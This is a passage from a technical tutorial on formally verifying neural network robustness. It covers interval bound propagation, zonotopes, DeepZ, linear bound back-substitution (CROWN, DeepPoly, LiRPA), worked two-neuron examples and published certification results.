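The function f(x) = 3x − x³ has range [−2, 2] on [−1, 1]. For a network that approximates f using five slices with δ = 1.6, IBP returns [−2, 1.2]. This interval is sound even though it leaves out part of f's range, because it contains all the outputs of the network, which only approximates f.

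*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi et al., 2020) extends the theorem to most common activations, including the sigmoid and tanh. The activation only has to rise from one limit to another, or be combined with itself into a function that does. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1. Multiplying x by a large number makes the rise nearly vertical, and differences of these steps mark out the cells of a grid.

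The grid is also why nobody builds these networks for images, since ten cells along each of 784 pixels would make 10^784 cells. A more efficient general method is unlikely, because Wang and colleagues also prove that estimating the range of a network with outputs in [0, 1] to within any fixed δ below 1/2 is NP-hard. If a polynomial-time procedure could turn any network into one with interval bounds that accurate, a single run of IBP on the result would solve the NP-hard problem. The result requires δ below 1/2 because always answering "exactly 1/2" gives an error of at most 1/2.

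### Why exact bounds are out of reach

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a seemingly opposite result using a data set of three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 are in the negative class and 0 is in the positive class. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around each point at every radius below 1, but no ReLU network allows IBP to certify all those radii.

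Suppose such a network f existed. It would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity f(−1) = f(1) = 0. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at several points, there is a box strictly inside the smallest box around those points for which IBP's output includes that value. For f, this gives an interval [a, b], with −1 < a ≤ b < 1, on which IBP cannot exclude 0. Enlarging an input box never shrinks IBP's output, so IBP also cannot exclude 0 on [−ε, ε] for some ε < 1 large enough that this interval contains [a, b], which contradicts the assumption.

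A family of networks with two hidden neurons shows how this fits with universal approximation. For k ≥ 1, let

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(kx − k + 1) − ReLU(−kx − k + 1)

Each of these networks classifies the three points correctly and is robust at every radius below 1. With k = 1, the network is 1 − |x|, and IBP on [−ε, ε] returns [1 − 2ε, 1], which certifies the middle point only for ε < 0.5. For general k the limit is 1 − 1/(2k), so k = 10 certifies the middle point at every radius below 0.95. IBP certifies the two outer points at every radius below 1, whatever the value of k. Increasing k brings the middle point's limit arbitrarily close to 1, but no finite k reaches it. This is because universal approximation allows any error δ > 0, while the impossibility result rules out δ = 0.

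*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that the limit does not apply to increasing or decreasing functions of one variable made of finitely many straight pieces. Each such function has a network for which IBP is exact on every interval. The network adds up clipped ramps that all rise or all fall, so they all reach their maximum at one end of the interval and their minimum at the other, and IBP loses no precision by treating them as independent. The function |x| has no such network, because it takes the same value at −1 and 1.

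Mirman and colleagues show that one hidden layer isn't enough for universal approximation with intervals, although it is enough for ordinary universal approximation. They place points 2 apart with alternating labels and require the network to output exactly 1 or −1 at each. For any radius α up to 1, IBP cannot certify any network with one hidden layer on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more such points. At α = 0.5, the limit is reached at nine points. The network needs more neurons to change direction at each point, and a neuron that switches on as x increases stays on for every larger x. Towards the ends of the row, the output is a small difference between large terms, and IBP adds up the sizes of those terms. Extra layers avoid this by clipping intermediate results.

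Mirman and colleagues offer these limits as an explanation for the gap between certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, then about 60%, and ordinary accuracy, then over 95%. The three-point theorem is at best a partial explanation, because it concerns regions that come arbitrarily close to touching. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists at any fixed radius that leaves space between the classes, though finding one of a usable size is the harder problem.

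The impossibility of exact bounds depends on real arithmetic. A computer's floating-point format has finitely many numbers, so the bounds need to be exact on only finitely many boxes. Hwang and colleagues prove that for any target function, rounded to floating point, some floating-point network has IBP bounds that match the function's minimum and maximum exactly on every box in [−1, 1]^d, where d is the number of inputs. This holds for ReLU and most other common activations, and even for the identity activation, because rounding errors make the otherwise linear layers nonlinear.

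## Keeping correlations with zonotopes

Interval bounds are loose because they ignore correlations between neurons that share inputs. A zonotope keeps much of this correlation by writing every neuron's value as a linear formula in one shared set of variables. Zonotopes take more computation than intervals but usually, though not always, give tighter bounds.

### Affine arithmetic

Affine arithmetic represents an uncertain quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols:

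x = a₀ + a₁ε₁ + … + a_kε_k, with every ε_i in [−1, 1]

The value ranges from a₀ − Σ|a_i| to a₀ + Σ|a_i|. Two quantities that share a symbol vary together. For a whole layer, the centres form a vector c and the weights form a matrix G, whose columns are the generators. The set of values that c + Gε can take is a zonotope, a convex shape with flat faces that is symmetric about c.

A box is a zonotope in which each coordinate has its own symbol, so an ℓ∞ ball around an image needs one symbol per pixel. A line segment between two images needs only one symbol, however many pixels change along it.

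Gehr and colleagues compare three shapes enclosing the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, their zonotope contains seven, and a general polyhedron contains five. But polyhedra were too slow to use, taking several days even on the smallest networks in their tests.

An affine layer Wx + b maps the centre to Wc + b and the generators to WG. This is exact because the layer only adds up multiples of each symbol, and terms of opposite sign cancel. Two affine layers in a row therefore give the exact radius |W₂W₁|ε from the previous section, rather than IBP's |W₂||W₁|ε. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) has an example of this cancellation with two linear layers. Intervals put the first output in [−2, 8], and the zonotope puts it in [1, 5], its exact range over the starting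 zonotope. The paper nonetheless lists zonotopes among the domains that cannot encode linear layers precisely.

### One unstable ReLU

Only an unstable ReLU needs approximating, because no linear formula can reproduce its bend. DeepZ, the verifier Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), encloses the ReLU's graph between two parallel lines and adds a new symbol for the position between them.

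Let the lines have slope λ, between 0 and 1. The difference ReLU(z) − λz is −λl at z = l, falls to 0 at z = 0, and rises to (1 − λ)u at z = u. The strip must therefore be as tall as the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u. Increasing λ raises the first and lowers the second, so the strip is thinnest where they are equal, at λ = u/(u − l). Its height is then −ul/(u − l). With μ equal to half that height, the new formula is

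h = λz + μ + με,  λ = u/(u − l),  μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

Here z stands for its whole formula, so h contains all of z's symbols, scaled by λ. If λ were 0, h would be u/2 + (u/2)ε, which is IBP's interval [0, u] with no link to the inputs.

The strip between z = l and z = u is a parallelogram of area −ul, twice that of the triangle from the first section. The two shapes have the same upper edge, but the parallelogram's lower edge is h = λz, which is negative whenever z is. DeepZ minimizes this area for each neuron separately, because minimizing the volume of the whole zonotope would take too long. It also stores each coefficient as a narrow interval and rounds outwards, so the bounds remain sound in floating-point arithmetic.

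### A better upper bound and a worse lower bound

In the two-neuron example network, x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂. Both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2], so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2:

h₁ = ε₁/2 + ε₂/2 + 1/2 + ε₃/2
h₂ = ε₁/2 − ε₂/2 + 1/2 + ε₄/2

Adding them cancels ε₂ and gives y = x₁ + 1 + ε₃/2 + ε₄/2, so y lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound of 3 proves y < 3.5, which IBP's bound of 4 does not, but it does not prove y < 2.5. The lower bound of −1 is looser than IBP's 0, which is also the true minimum.

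The lower bound is worse because the parallelograms allow negative outputs, whereas IBP's interval for a ReLU output never goes below 0. At x = (−1, 0), both pre-activations are −1, so both neurons output 0, but the lower edges allow h₁ = h₂ = −1/2.

This can decide whether a proof succeeds. The previous section's classifier had the margin h₂ + 1, and intervals give that margin a lower bound of 1. The zonotope allows h₂ to be as low as −1, so its lower bound on the margin is 0 and it fails to certify the prediction.

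The zonotope for (h₁, h₂) is an octagon of area 7, larger than IBP's square of area 4. It gives a better upper bound on y only because it excludes the corner (2, 2).

The true values lie in both shapes, so a verifier can compute both and use the tighter bound at each end, which gives [0, 3] here. The overlap of a zonotope and a box is usually not a zonotope, so the verifier stores the two descriptions side by side. It can also use the tighter pre-activation bounds to compute λ and μ for the next layer. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement in DeepPoly, a verifier based on linear bounds, where each neuron's value must satisfy both an interval and a pair of linear bounds.

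### From AI2 to DeepZ

AI2, the earlier verifier by Gehr and colleagues, handles each unstable ReLU by cutting the zonotope at z = 0, setting the neuron to zero in the negative part, and enclosing both parts in a new zonotope. The cut pieces and their union are usually not zonotopes, so cutting and joining both add points that no input produces. To lose less precision, AI2 can keep up to N zonotopes instead of one. When there are more than N, it merges the two whose bounding boxes have the closest centres.

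Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on images in which every pixel above a brightness threshold could independently become brighter. These input sets are easier than ℓ∞ balls because only the bright pixels change. Ten images and six thresholds gave 60 properties per network. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, boxes proved 11 properties and single zonotopes proved 43. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same shape, boxes proved 25 and single zonotopes proved 35. With up to 64 zonotopes, AI2 proved 57 properties of a six-layer MNIST network, while the exact solver Reluplex proved 3 within its limit of one hour per property. AI2 also handled convolutional networks with up to 53,000 neurons, taking up to an hour per property on CIFAR-10.

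They also certified straight lines of images, each starting at a test image and running in the direction of a simple gradient attack. Each certificate covers only that direction. Over 20 images, the average certified length was 0.026 for a normally trained network and 0.209 for one trained against projected gradient descent.

DeepZ proved more than AI2, and ran faster, on the 610-neuron network that Singh and colleagues used to compare them. Its ReLU step needs no cutting or merging, and its running time is proportional to the number of symbols. The table gives DeepZ's results on 100 test images with ℓ∞ balls of radius ε.

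| Dataset | Hidden neurons | ε | Certified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

All these networks had training designed to make them easy to certify, so the percentages say little about ordinary networks of the same size.

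### Limiting the number of symbols

The first three rows of the table are for the same architecture, and the time more than triples as ε grows. A larger ball makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds a symbol that every later layer has to process. In a network with L layers of p neurons, most of them unstable, each formula at layer i has about ip symbols. Multiplying the p × p weight matrix by the p × ip generator matrix takes about ip³ operations, so the total grows as L²p³, compared with Lp² for intervals.

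Order reduction replaces many generators with a few that enclose the same set. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) does this in three steps.

1. Choose p independent directions as the columns of a matrix B.
2. Write each old generator as a combination of these directions, which gives the matrix B⁻¹G.
3. For each direction, add up the absolute values of its coefficients over all the old generators, and scale the direction by the total.

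The choice of directions affects the bound. In the example, the pair (h₁, h₂) has four generators, (1/2, 1/2), (1/2, −1/2), (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2). Reducing them to the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives a box and loosens the bound on y from [−1, 3] to [−2, 4]. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) keep y in [−1, 3] but loosen the range of each neuron from [−1, 2] to [−1.5, 2.5]. Müller and colleagues use the principal components of the old generators, which are the directions in which those generators are most spread out. Whichever directions are used, the new symbols are no longer tied to particular inputs, so a later layer cannot cancel them against the original x₁ and x₂.

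A hybrid zonotope adds a box to an ordinary zonotope, giving each neuron i an independent error of up to b_i. The ReLU step adds its new error μ to b_i instead of creating another generator. At the next affine layer, a verifier can either turn these errors into generators, which is exact but increases the number of generators, or apply the interval rule |W|b, which keeps that number fixed. The interval rule loses no precision in the example because ε₃ and ε₄ each appear only once in y. In a deeper network, one neuron's error can reach the output along several paths, and the interval rule prevents those contributions from cancelling.

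### Networks that a fixed point defines

Some networks have no fixed number of layers. A monotone deep equilibrium model applies the same step repeatedly until its internal state s stops changing, then reads the answer from that state. The final state satisfies an equation of the form

s = ReLU(Ws + Ux + b)

and the model's construction guarantees exactly one solution for every input x. A verifier that added symbols at every iteration would have no limit on their number.

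Müller and colleagues avoid this with a containment test. Their verifier, Craft, applies the solver to a shape one step at a time until the new shape lies inside the previous one. Any real iteration that starts inside the new shape then stays inside it. The solver always converges to the unique solution, so the new shape must contain the solution for every input in the set. Further steps can then tighten it.

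Deciding exactly whether one zonotope contains another is coNP-complete, so Craft uses a CH-Zonotope (Containing-Hybrid-Zonotope), a hybrid zonotope designed for a faster containment test. Order reduction gives the outer shape an invertible p × p generator matrix A. If the two shapes have the same centre and the same box part, the outer one contains the inner one, with generators A′, when every row of |A⁻¹A′| sums to at most 1. A correction term handles different centres and boxes. The test takes on the order of p³ operations when the number of inner generators is proportional to p. Passing it is sufficient but not necessary for containment, so the test can miss some true containments.

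On an MNIST model with an 87-dimensional state, Craft certified 30 of 100 images at ε = 0.05, at about 16 seconds per image. The best earlier method, based on semidefinite programming, certified 24 and took 600 seconds. A projected gradient descent attack failed on 75 images, so between 30 and 75 of the images are robust. Craft certified no images when it used only the box part. It certified 24 when it used the minimum-area slope λ everywhere instead of tuning it, so the smallest parallelogram at each neuron does not always give the best final bound. Craft also enlarges its shapes slightly before testing containment. Without this step, it found a contained shape for only half the images and certified nine.

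### Curved and asymmetric shapes

Zonotopes are convex and symmetric, but the set of values that a layer can produce is often neither. Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of the symbols. For example, the pairs (x, x²) with x in [−1, 1] are exactly (ε, ε²), while any convex enclosure of this curve also contains (0, 1). The added precision requires more computation. With 784 symbols, there are 307,720 possible terms of degree two. Finding the exact range of a polynomial over a box is also NP-hard in general, so a verifier usually has to bound it approximately. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) applies these shapes to analog circuits whose components vary from chip to chip.

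A constrained zonotope keeps the linear formula but adds linear constraints on the symbols. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines constrained zonotopes and presents a method that trains and verifies a network at the same time. With enough symbols and constraints, these shapes can represent any bounded convex polyhedron. Adding h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z cuts each parallelogram to the triangle, which gives y in [0, 3] on the example without a separate box. However, the sum Σ|a_i| no longer gives the exact range. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) notes that exact bounds require two linear programs per dimension, which are hard to run efficiently on a GPU, so its method approximates the bounds.

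*Out of the Shadows* uses constraints to narrow the input set. For instance, to prove y < 2.5 in the example, we can look for inputs that might give y ≥ 2.5. Since y = x₁ + 1 + ε₃/2 + ε₄/2 and the last two terms add up to at most 1, any such input has x₁ ≥ 0.5. On the smaller box, with x₁ in [0.5, 1], both pre-activations lie in [−0.5, 2]. The slope rises to 0.8, μ falls to 0.2, and y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4. This proves the property in two passes without splitting into cases.

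On the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, this refinement reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652. Each subproblem took longer, so the average time rose slightly, from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, but the slowest instance took 15 seconds instead of 33. The verifier solved 99.5% of instances with or without the refinement.

The refinement is part of CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich that also verifies networks controlling moving systems such as cars. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a version that relied mainly on polynomial zonotopes. CORA's 2025 entry used ordinary zonotopes, with input refinement and splitting of both inputs and neurons. Ladner and colleagues describe the same approach in 2026. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA's zonotopes to verify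 language models. Later sections cover zonotopes for attention layers and zonotopes that carry probabilities.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyRAT, which uses several kinds of zonotope, finished third of seven tools and CORA fourth. CORA attempted only nine of the 25 benchmarks, which partly explains its rank. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds on each neuron instead of zonotopes.

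## Substituting linear bounds back to the input

Linear bound propagation gives each neuron a lower bound and an upper bound, each a linear function of earlier neurons, whereas a zonotope describes each neuron with a single formula. The two bounds need not be parallel. To bound the output, a verifier starts from the output's formula and replaces the neurons in it with their bounds, one layer at a time, until only the inputs remain. This procedure, called back-substitution, is the central step in the verifiers CROWN and DeepPoly.

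### The procedure

Suppose we already know the pre-activation bounds l and u of every ReLU neuron. Only the unstable ones need approximating. Each gets the upper edge of its triangle and one lower line, whose slope α can be anything from 0 to 1:

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

An upper bound on the output y then takes five steps.

1. Write y as a linear function v + Σ_j w_j h_j of the last hidden layer.
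2. Replace each h_j with its upper line if w_j is positive and with its lower line if w_j is negative, since multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality.
3. Replace each pre-activation with its exact formula in terms of the layer before, and add up the coefficients of each neuron in that layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain, which gives y ≤ a·x + b.
5. Maximize a·x + b over the input set.

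If L_j and U_j are the two lines for neuron j, step 2 is the inequality

y ≤ v + Σ_j ( max(w_j, 0)·U_j + min(w_j, 0)·L_j )

Each replacement can only raise the expression, so the final value is a valid upper bound. For a lower bound, we swap L_j and U_j and minimize at the end. To certify a classification, we start from the margin rather than from two separate scores, as with intervals.

Step 5 needs no solver when the input set is a ball. For all x within distance ε of x₀ in the ℓp norm, the maximum and minimum of a·x + b are

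a·x₀ + b ± ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm ‖·‖_q is the dual of the norm that defines the ball. For ℓ∞ and Euclidean balls, this gives the two formulas from the section on input sets. For an ℓ1 ball, which limits the total absolute change across all pixels, the dual norm is the largest absolute coefficient.

If a verifier kept both lower edges of the triangle, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, an expression with p positive coefficients would have 2^p lower bounds after one substitution, because either edge could be used for each of the p neurons. With only one lower line per neuron, the expression stays a single linear function however deep the network is.

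### Choosing the lower line

In the two-neuron example network, y = h₁ + h₂, and both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2]. Both coefficients are positive, so the upper bound uses the upper edges, h ≤ z/2 + 1:

y ≤ z₁/2 + z₂/2 + 2 = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

As with the zonotope, x₂ cancels, and the result again proves y < 3.5 but not y < 2.5. The triangles themselves allow h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 at the input (1, 0), so no method that relaxes the two neurons separately can prove an upper bound on y below 3 from these pre-activation bounds.

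The lower bound depends on the slope α. If both neurons use the same α, then y ≥ α(z₁ + z₂) = 2αx₁, which is at least −2α. Setting α = 0 gives the exact lower bound of 0, and α = 1 gives −2.

The usual rule picks the slope that minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU's graph. That area is

αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2

This is linear in α, so the minimum is at an endpoint, which is slope 1 if u > −l and slope 0 if u < −l. In the example, u = −l = 2 and the area is 2 for every slope, so the rule does not favor a bound of 0 over one of −2. For the earlier classifier with margin h₂ + 1, the choice between these slopes determines whether the proof succeeds. Slope 0 gives a lower bound of 1 on the margin, which certifies the prediction, while slope 1 gives −1, which does not. The area rule sets each neuron's slope without accounting for how the rest of the network uses that neuron's output.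 A later section covers methods that choose slopes by optimizing the final bound.

### From symbolic intervals to CROWN and DeepPoly

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presented ReluVal, which keeps each neuron as an equation in the inputs for as long as it can. Its example has two inputs, x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], and two hidden neurons that compute 2x + 3y and x + y. The output, a steering angle, is the first neuron minus the second. Plain intervals give [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22]. Both neurons are always on, so ReluVal can subtract the equations to get x + 2y, whose range is [6, 16]. This proves that the steering angle stays below 20.

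When a ReLU is unstable, ReluVal replaces the neuron's equation with numeric bounds, which loses the link to the inputs. Both neurons in the two-neuron example are unstable, so ReluVal's symbolic intervals give [0, 4], the same as IBP. ReluVal compensates by splitting the input box, and with splitting it ran on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, the exact solver from the first section, in tests mostly on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

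A few months later, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) described ReluVal's successor, Neurify, which keeps equations for unstable neurons too. Neurify multiplies the neuron's lower equation by u/(u − l). For the upper equation, it subtracts l first and then multiplies by the same formula. In each case, l and u are the lower and upper bounds of the equation being scaled. On average, this removed about 60% more of the overestimation than ReluVal's symbolic intervals did. The neuron's lower bound can still be looser than in ReluVal, because Neurify's lower equation can go below zero and ReluVal's bound cannot.

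In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) independently developed a similar relaxation for an algorithm called Fast-Lin. Its upper and lower lines both have slope u/(u − l), so the slope of a neuron's replacement doesn't depend on the sign of its coefficient. Weng and colleagues chose parallel lines because one set of input coefficients then works for both the upper and the lower bound. Their layer-by-layer bounds match a procedure that Wong and Kolter had derived from the dual of a linear program. The two lines are also the upper and lower edges of DeepZ's parallelogram, and DeepZ and Fast-Lin are equally precise on fully connected ReLU networks.

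In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN, which drops the requirement that the lines be parallel and sets the lower slope for each neuron by the area rule. Two months later, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) arrived at nearly the same method, DeepPoly, in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. CROWN came out of work on computing certified radii by optimization, while DeepPoly is an abstract domain with a soundness proof for each transformer. The table compares their results on the two-neuron example without splitting.

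| Verifier | Lower bound of an unstable ReLU | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | the number 0 (and the number u above) | [0, 4] |
| Neurify and Fast-Lin | slope u/(u − l) | [−1, 3] |
| CROWN | slope 0 or 1 by area, 1 in a tie | [−2, 3] |
| DeepPoly | slope 0 or 1 by area, 0 in a tie | [0, 3] |

For ReLU networks, CROWN and DeepPoly choose different lower lines only in a tie, but they draw different lines for smooth activations such as the sigmoid, which a later section covers. CROWN's formulas cover any ℓp ball, while DeepPoly starts from a box. CROWN can also replace some lines with quadratic functions. The original CROWN experiments used only fully connected networks, while DeepPoly also handled convolutions and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in a group.

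*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) writes DeepPoly's interval and two linear bounds for each neuron as ⟨l, u, L, U⟩. In the original design, the interval [l, u] must contain every value that the linear bounds allow. If a ReLU output h has the lower linear bound h ≥ z, the stored l is therefore the lower bound of z, which can be negative even though h is never negative.

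Like DeepZ, DeepPoly accounts for rounding by storing each coefficient as a narrow interval. If that interval includes both positive and negative values, the coefficient's sign is unknown and step 2 cannot choose a line, so the verifier multiplies the coefficient by the neuron's stored interval instead. Singh and colleagues point out that Fast-Lin, by contrast, is unsound in floating-point arithmetic.

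### Bounding every layer before the output

The procedure requires l and u for every neuron. These bounds determine which neurons are unstable and where the upper line goes, and a line that is valid for z in [−1, 1] can be invalid at z = 2. A verifier therefore has to bound the layers in order. The first layer's pre-activations are linear functions of the input, so step 5 alone gives their exact ranges, which determine the lines for that layer. The verifier then treats each pre-activation in the second layer as an output and substitutes back to the input. It repeats this for each later layer.

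The worked example by Singh and colleagues shows how this goes. It uses the two-neuron network as its first layer and adds another:

z₃ = h₁ + h₂, z₄ = h₁ − h₂, o = ReLU(z₃) + ReLU(z₄) + 1

With slope 0 for the first layer's lower lines, back-substitution gives z₃ in [0, 3] and z₄ in [−2, 2]. The third neuron is always on, so only the fourth needs a relaxation, ReLU(z₄) ≤ z₄/2 + 1. Substituting both formulas and collecting terms gives

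o ≤ z₃ + z₄/2 + 2 = 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 2

Replacing h₁ and h₂ with their upper lines gives o ≤ x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4 ≤ 5.5. The true maximum is 5, at (1, 1).

A poor line in an early layer can loosen the result even if the final substitution never uses it. Here, the coefficients of h₁ and h₂ are both positive, so the upper bound on o uses only their upper lines. But if we had chosen slope 1 for their lower lines, the computed bounds would be [−2, 3] for z₃ and [−3, 3] for z₄. Both second-layer neurons would then be unstable, and the upper bound on o would rise to 6.

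These intermediate bounds account for most of the computation. In a network with m layers of n neurons, bounding layer k means multiplying an n × n matrix of coefficients by each of the k − 1 earlier weight matrices, and each product takes about n³ operations. The total over all layers is about m²n³/2, so the number of operations grows with the square of the depth, as it does for zonotopes when most neurons are unstable. With 1,000 inputs, ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and ten outputs, bounding the hidden layers takes about 45 billion multiplications, while the final pass from the outputs takes 0.1 billion.

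Finding a certified radius takes longer still, because a larger ε changes the lines at every neuron. Fast-Lin and CROWN therefore use binary search to find the largest ε they can certify, recomputing every layer for each value they try.

### Cheaper ways to get the intermediate bounds

One way to reduce computation is to stop the substitution early. Singh and colleagues note that DeepPoly can stop at any layer and use that layer's stored intervals, or substitute all the way back for only some of the neurons. If every substitution stops after a fixed number of layers, the computation grows only linearly with depth. In the example, stopping the last substitution at 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 2 and using h₁, h₂ ≤ 2 gives o ≤ 6.

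Forward mode instead keeps two linear functions of the inputs for every neuron and computes them layer by layer, much as Neurify does. It visits each layer only once and takes about n²n₀ operations per layer, where n₀ is the number of inputs. It therefore needs less computation than full back-substitution when n₀ is below roughly mn/2. This suits networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks, which have five.

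Forward mode can give looser bounds because it replaces a neuron with its upper or lower line before computing the neuron's total effect on the output. In the example, h₂ raises o through z₃, with coefficient 1, and lowers it through z₄, with coefficient −1/2. Back-substitution adds these coefficients to get 1/2 and then uses only the upper line. Forward mode has already replaced h₂ with its upper line in the bound on z₃ and with its lower line in the bound on z₄, so nothing cancels and the result is o ≤ 6.

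A third variant, CROWN-IBP, computes all the intermediate bounds with interval propagation, then does one backward pass from the outputs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed it for training in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). Training requires new bounds at every step, and full linear relaxations can make it hundreds of times slower. The computation in CROWN-IBP's backward pass grows in proportion to the number of outputs, which is usually small.

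| Method | Upper bound on o |
|---|---|
| IBP | 7 |
| Forward mode | 6 |
| Last substitution stopped at the first hidden layer | 6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 5.5 |
| Full back-substitution | 5.5 |
| True maximum | 5 |

CROWN-IBP loses no precision here because interval arithmetic also gives z₃ ≥ 0 and z₄ ∈ [−2, 2]. In deeper networks, the interval bounds widen with every layer, so more neurons look unstable and their triangles are larger.

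Training with a mixture of the IBP and CROWN-IBP margins gave better networks than training with IBP alone. The mixture remains sound because a weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the share of test images misclassified or uncertified fell from 8.55% for the best earlier IBP result to 7.02%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, it fell from 55.88% to 46.03%.

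Zhang and colleagues also found that CROWN can be far looser than IBP on a network trained with IBP. On one such MNIST network, with ε = 0.3, IBP left 10.68% of images misclassified or uncertified, and CROWN left 65.26%. Part of the reason may be that CROWN's lower lines allow negative ReLU outputs, as in the two-neuron example, while IBP's intervals do not. As with zonotopes, a verifier can compute both bounds and keep the tighter one.

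### Any computation graph

The five steps assume a plain stack of layers. Many networks have branches that split and rejoin, and for several years researchers derived the bounds by hand for each new design, including residual, recurrent and graph networks. Xu, Shi and colleagues automated these derivations in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). They use the name linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis (LiRPA) for the whole family of methods, including Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly.

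The algorithm treats a network as a graph without cycles, in which each node is an input or an operation. In backward mode, each node i has two coefficient matrices, one for the lower bound on the output and one for the upper bound.

1. Give the output node the identity matrix and every other node zero, which states only that the output equals itself.
2. Take a node for which every later node that depends on it, and that leads to the output, is finished.
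3. Apply the rule for that node's operation, which turns its term in the bound into linear terms in its own inputs plus a constant.
4. Add the new coefficients to those already stored at the input nodes, and reset the finished node to zero.
5. Continue until only input nodes have coefficients, then optimize over the input set as before.

The order in step 2 keeps the bounds tight when a node feeds several branches. In the example, h₂ feeds both z₃ and z₄. The algorithm adds their contributions before checking the sign of the sum, which preserves the cancellation that forward mode loses.

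Each operation needs only one rule, and Xu and colleagues prove that the combined result is sound if every rule is. Backpropagation similarly computes gradients for any network from a rule for each operation, but bound propagation also needs the intermediate bounds first. A later section covers rules for operations other than ReLU.

The same algorithm works for inputs other than images. In one application to sentiment analysis, an attacker can replace words with synonyms. Dynamic programming can then perform the last step, which is to minimize a linear function over a finite set of substitutions. Network weights can also be input nodes, so that the bounds cover every small change to the weights instead of the data. Xu and colleagues used this to train a network whose loss provably changes little under small changes to its weights. They also trained certifiably robust versions of a transformer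 and of image networks such as DenseNet and ResNeXt, which earlier implementations did not support.

### What the first experiments found

Weng and colleagues compared certified ℓ∞ radii with exact ones on MNIST networks small enough for Reluplex. On a two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.0309, while the exact average was 0.0777. Solving a linear program with the full triangle at every neuron raised the certified radius only to 0.0319. Most of the gap therefore came from relaxing each neuron separately rather than keeping a single lower line. Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

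CROWN's adaptive slopes increased the certified radius by about a fifth to a quarter over Fast-Lin on larger networks. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average certified ℓ∞ radius rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169, and the time per image rose from 9 to 17 seconds on one processor core. If pixel values span a range of 1, a radius of 0.00169 is less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. The network was not trained to be easy to certify, so the small radius may reflect both loose bounds and a network that lacks robustness.

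Singh and colleagues instead fixed ε and counted how many correctly classified images DeepPoly and DeepZ could certify, using the first 100 test images of each dataset.

| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
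| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

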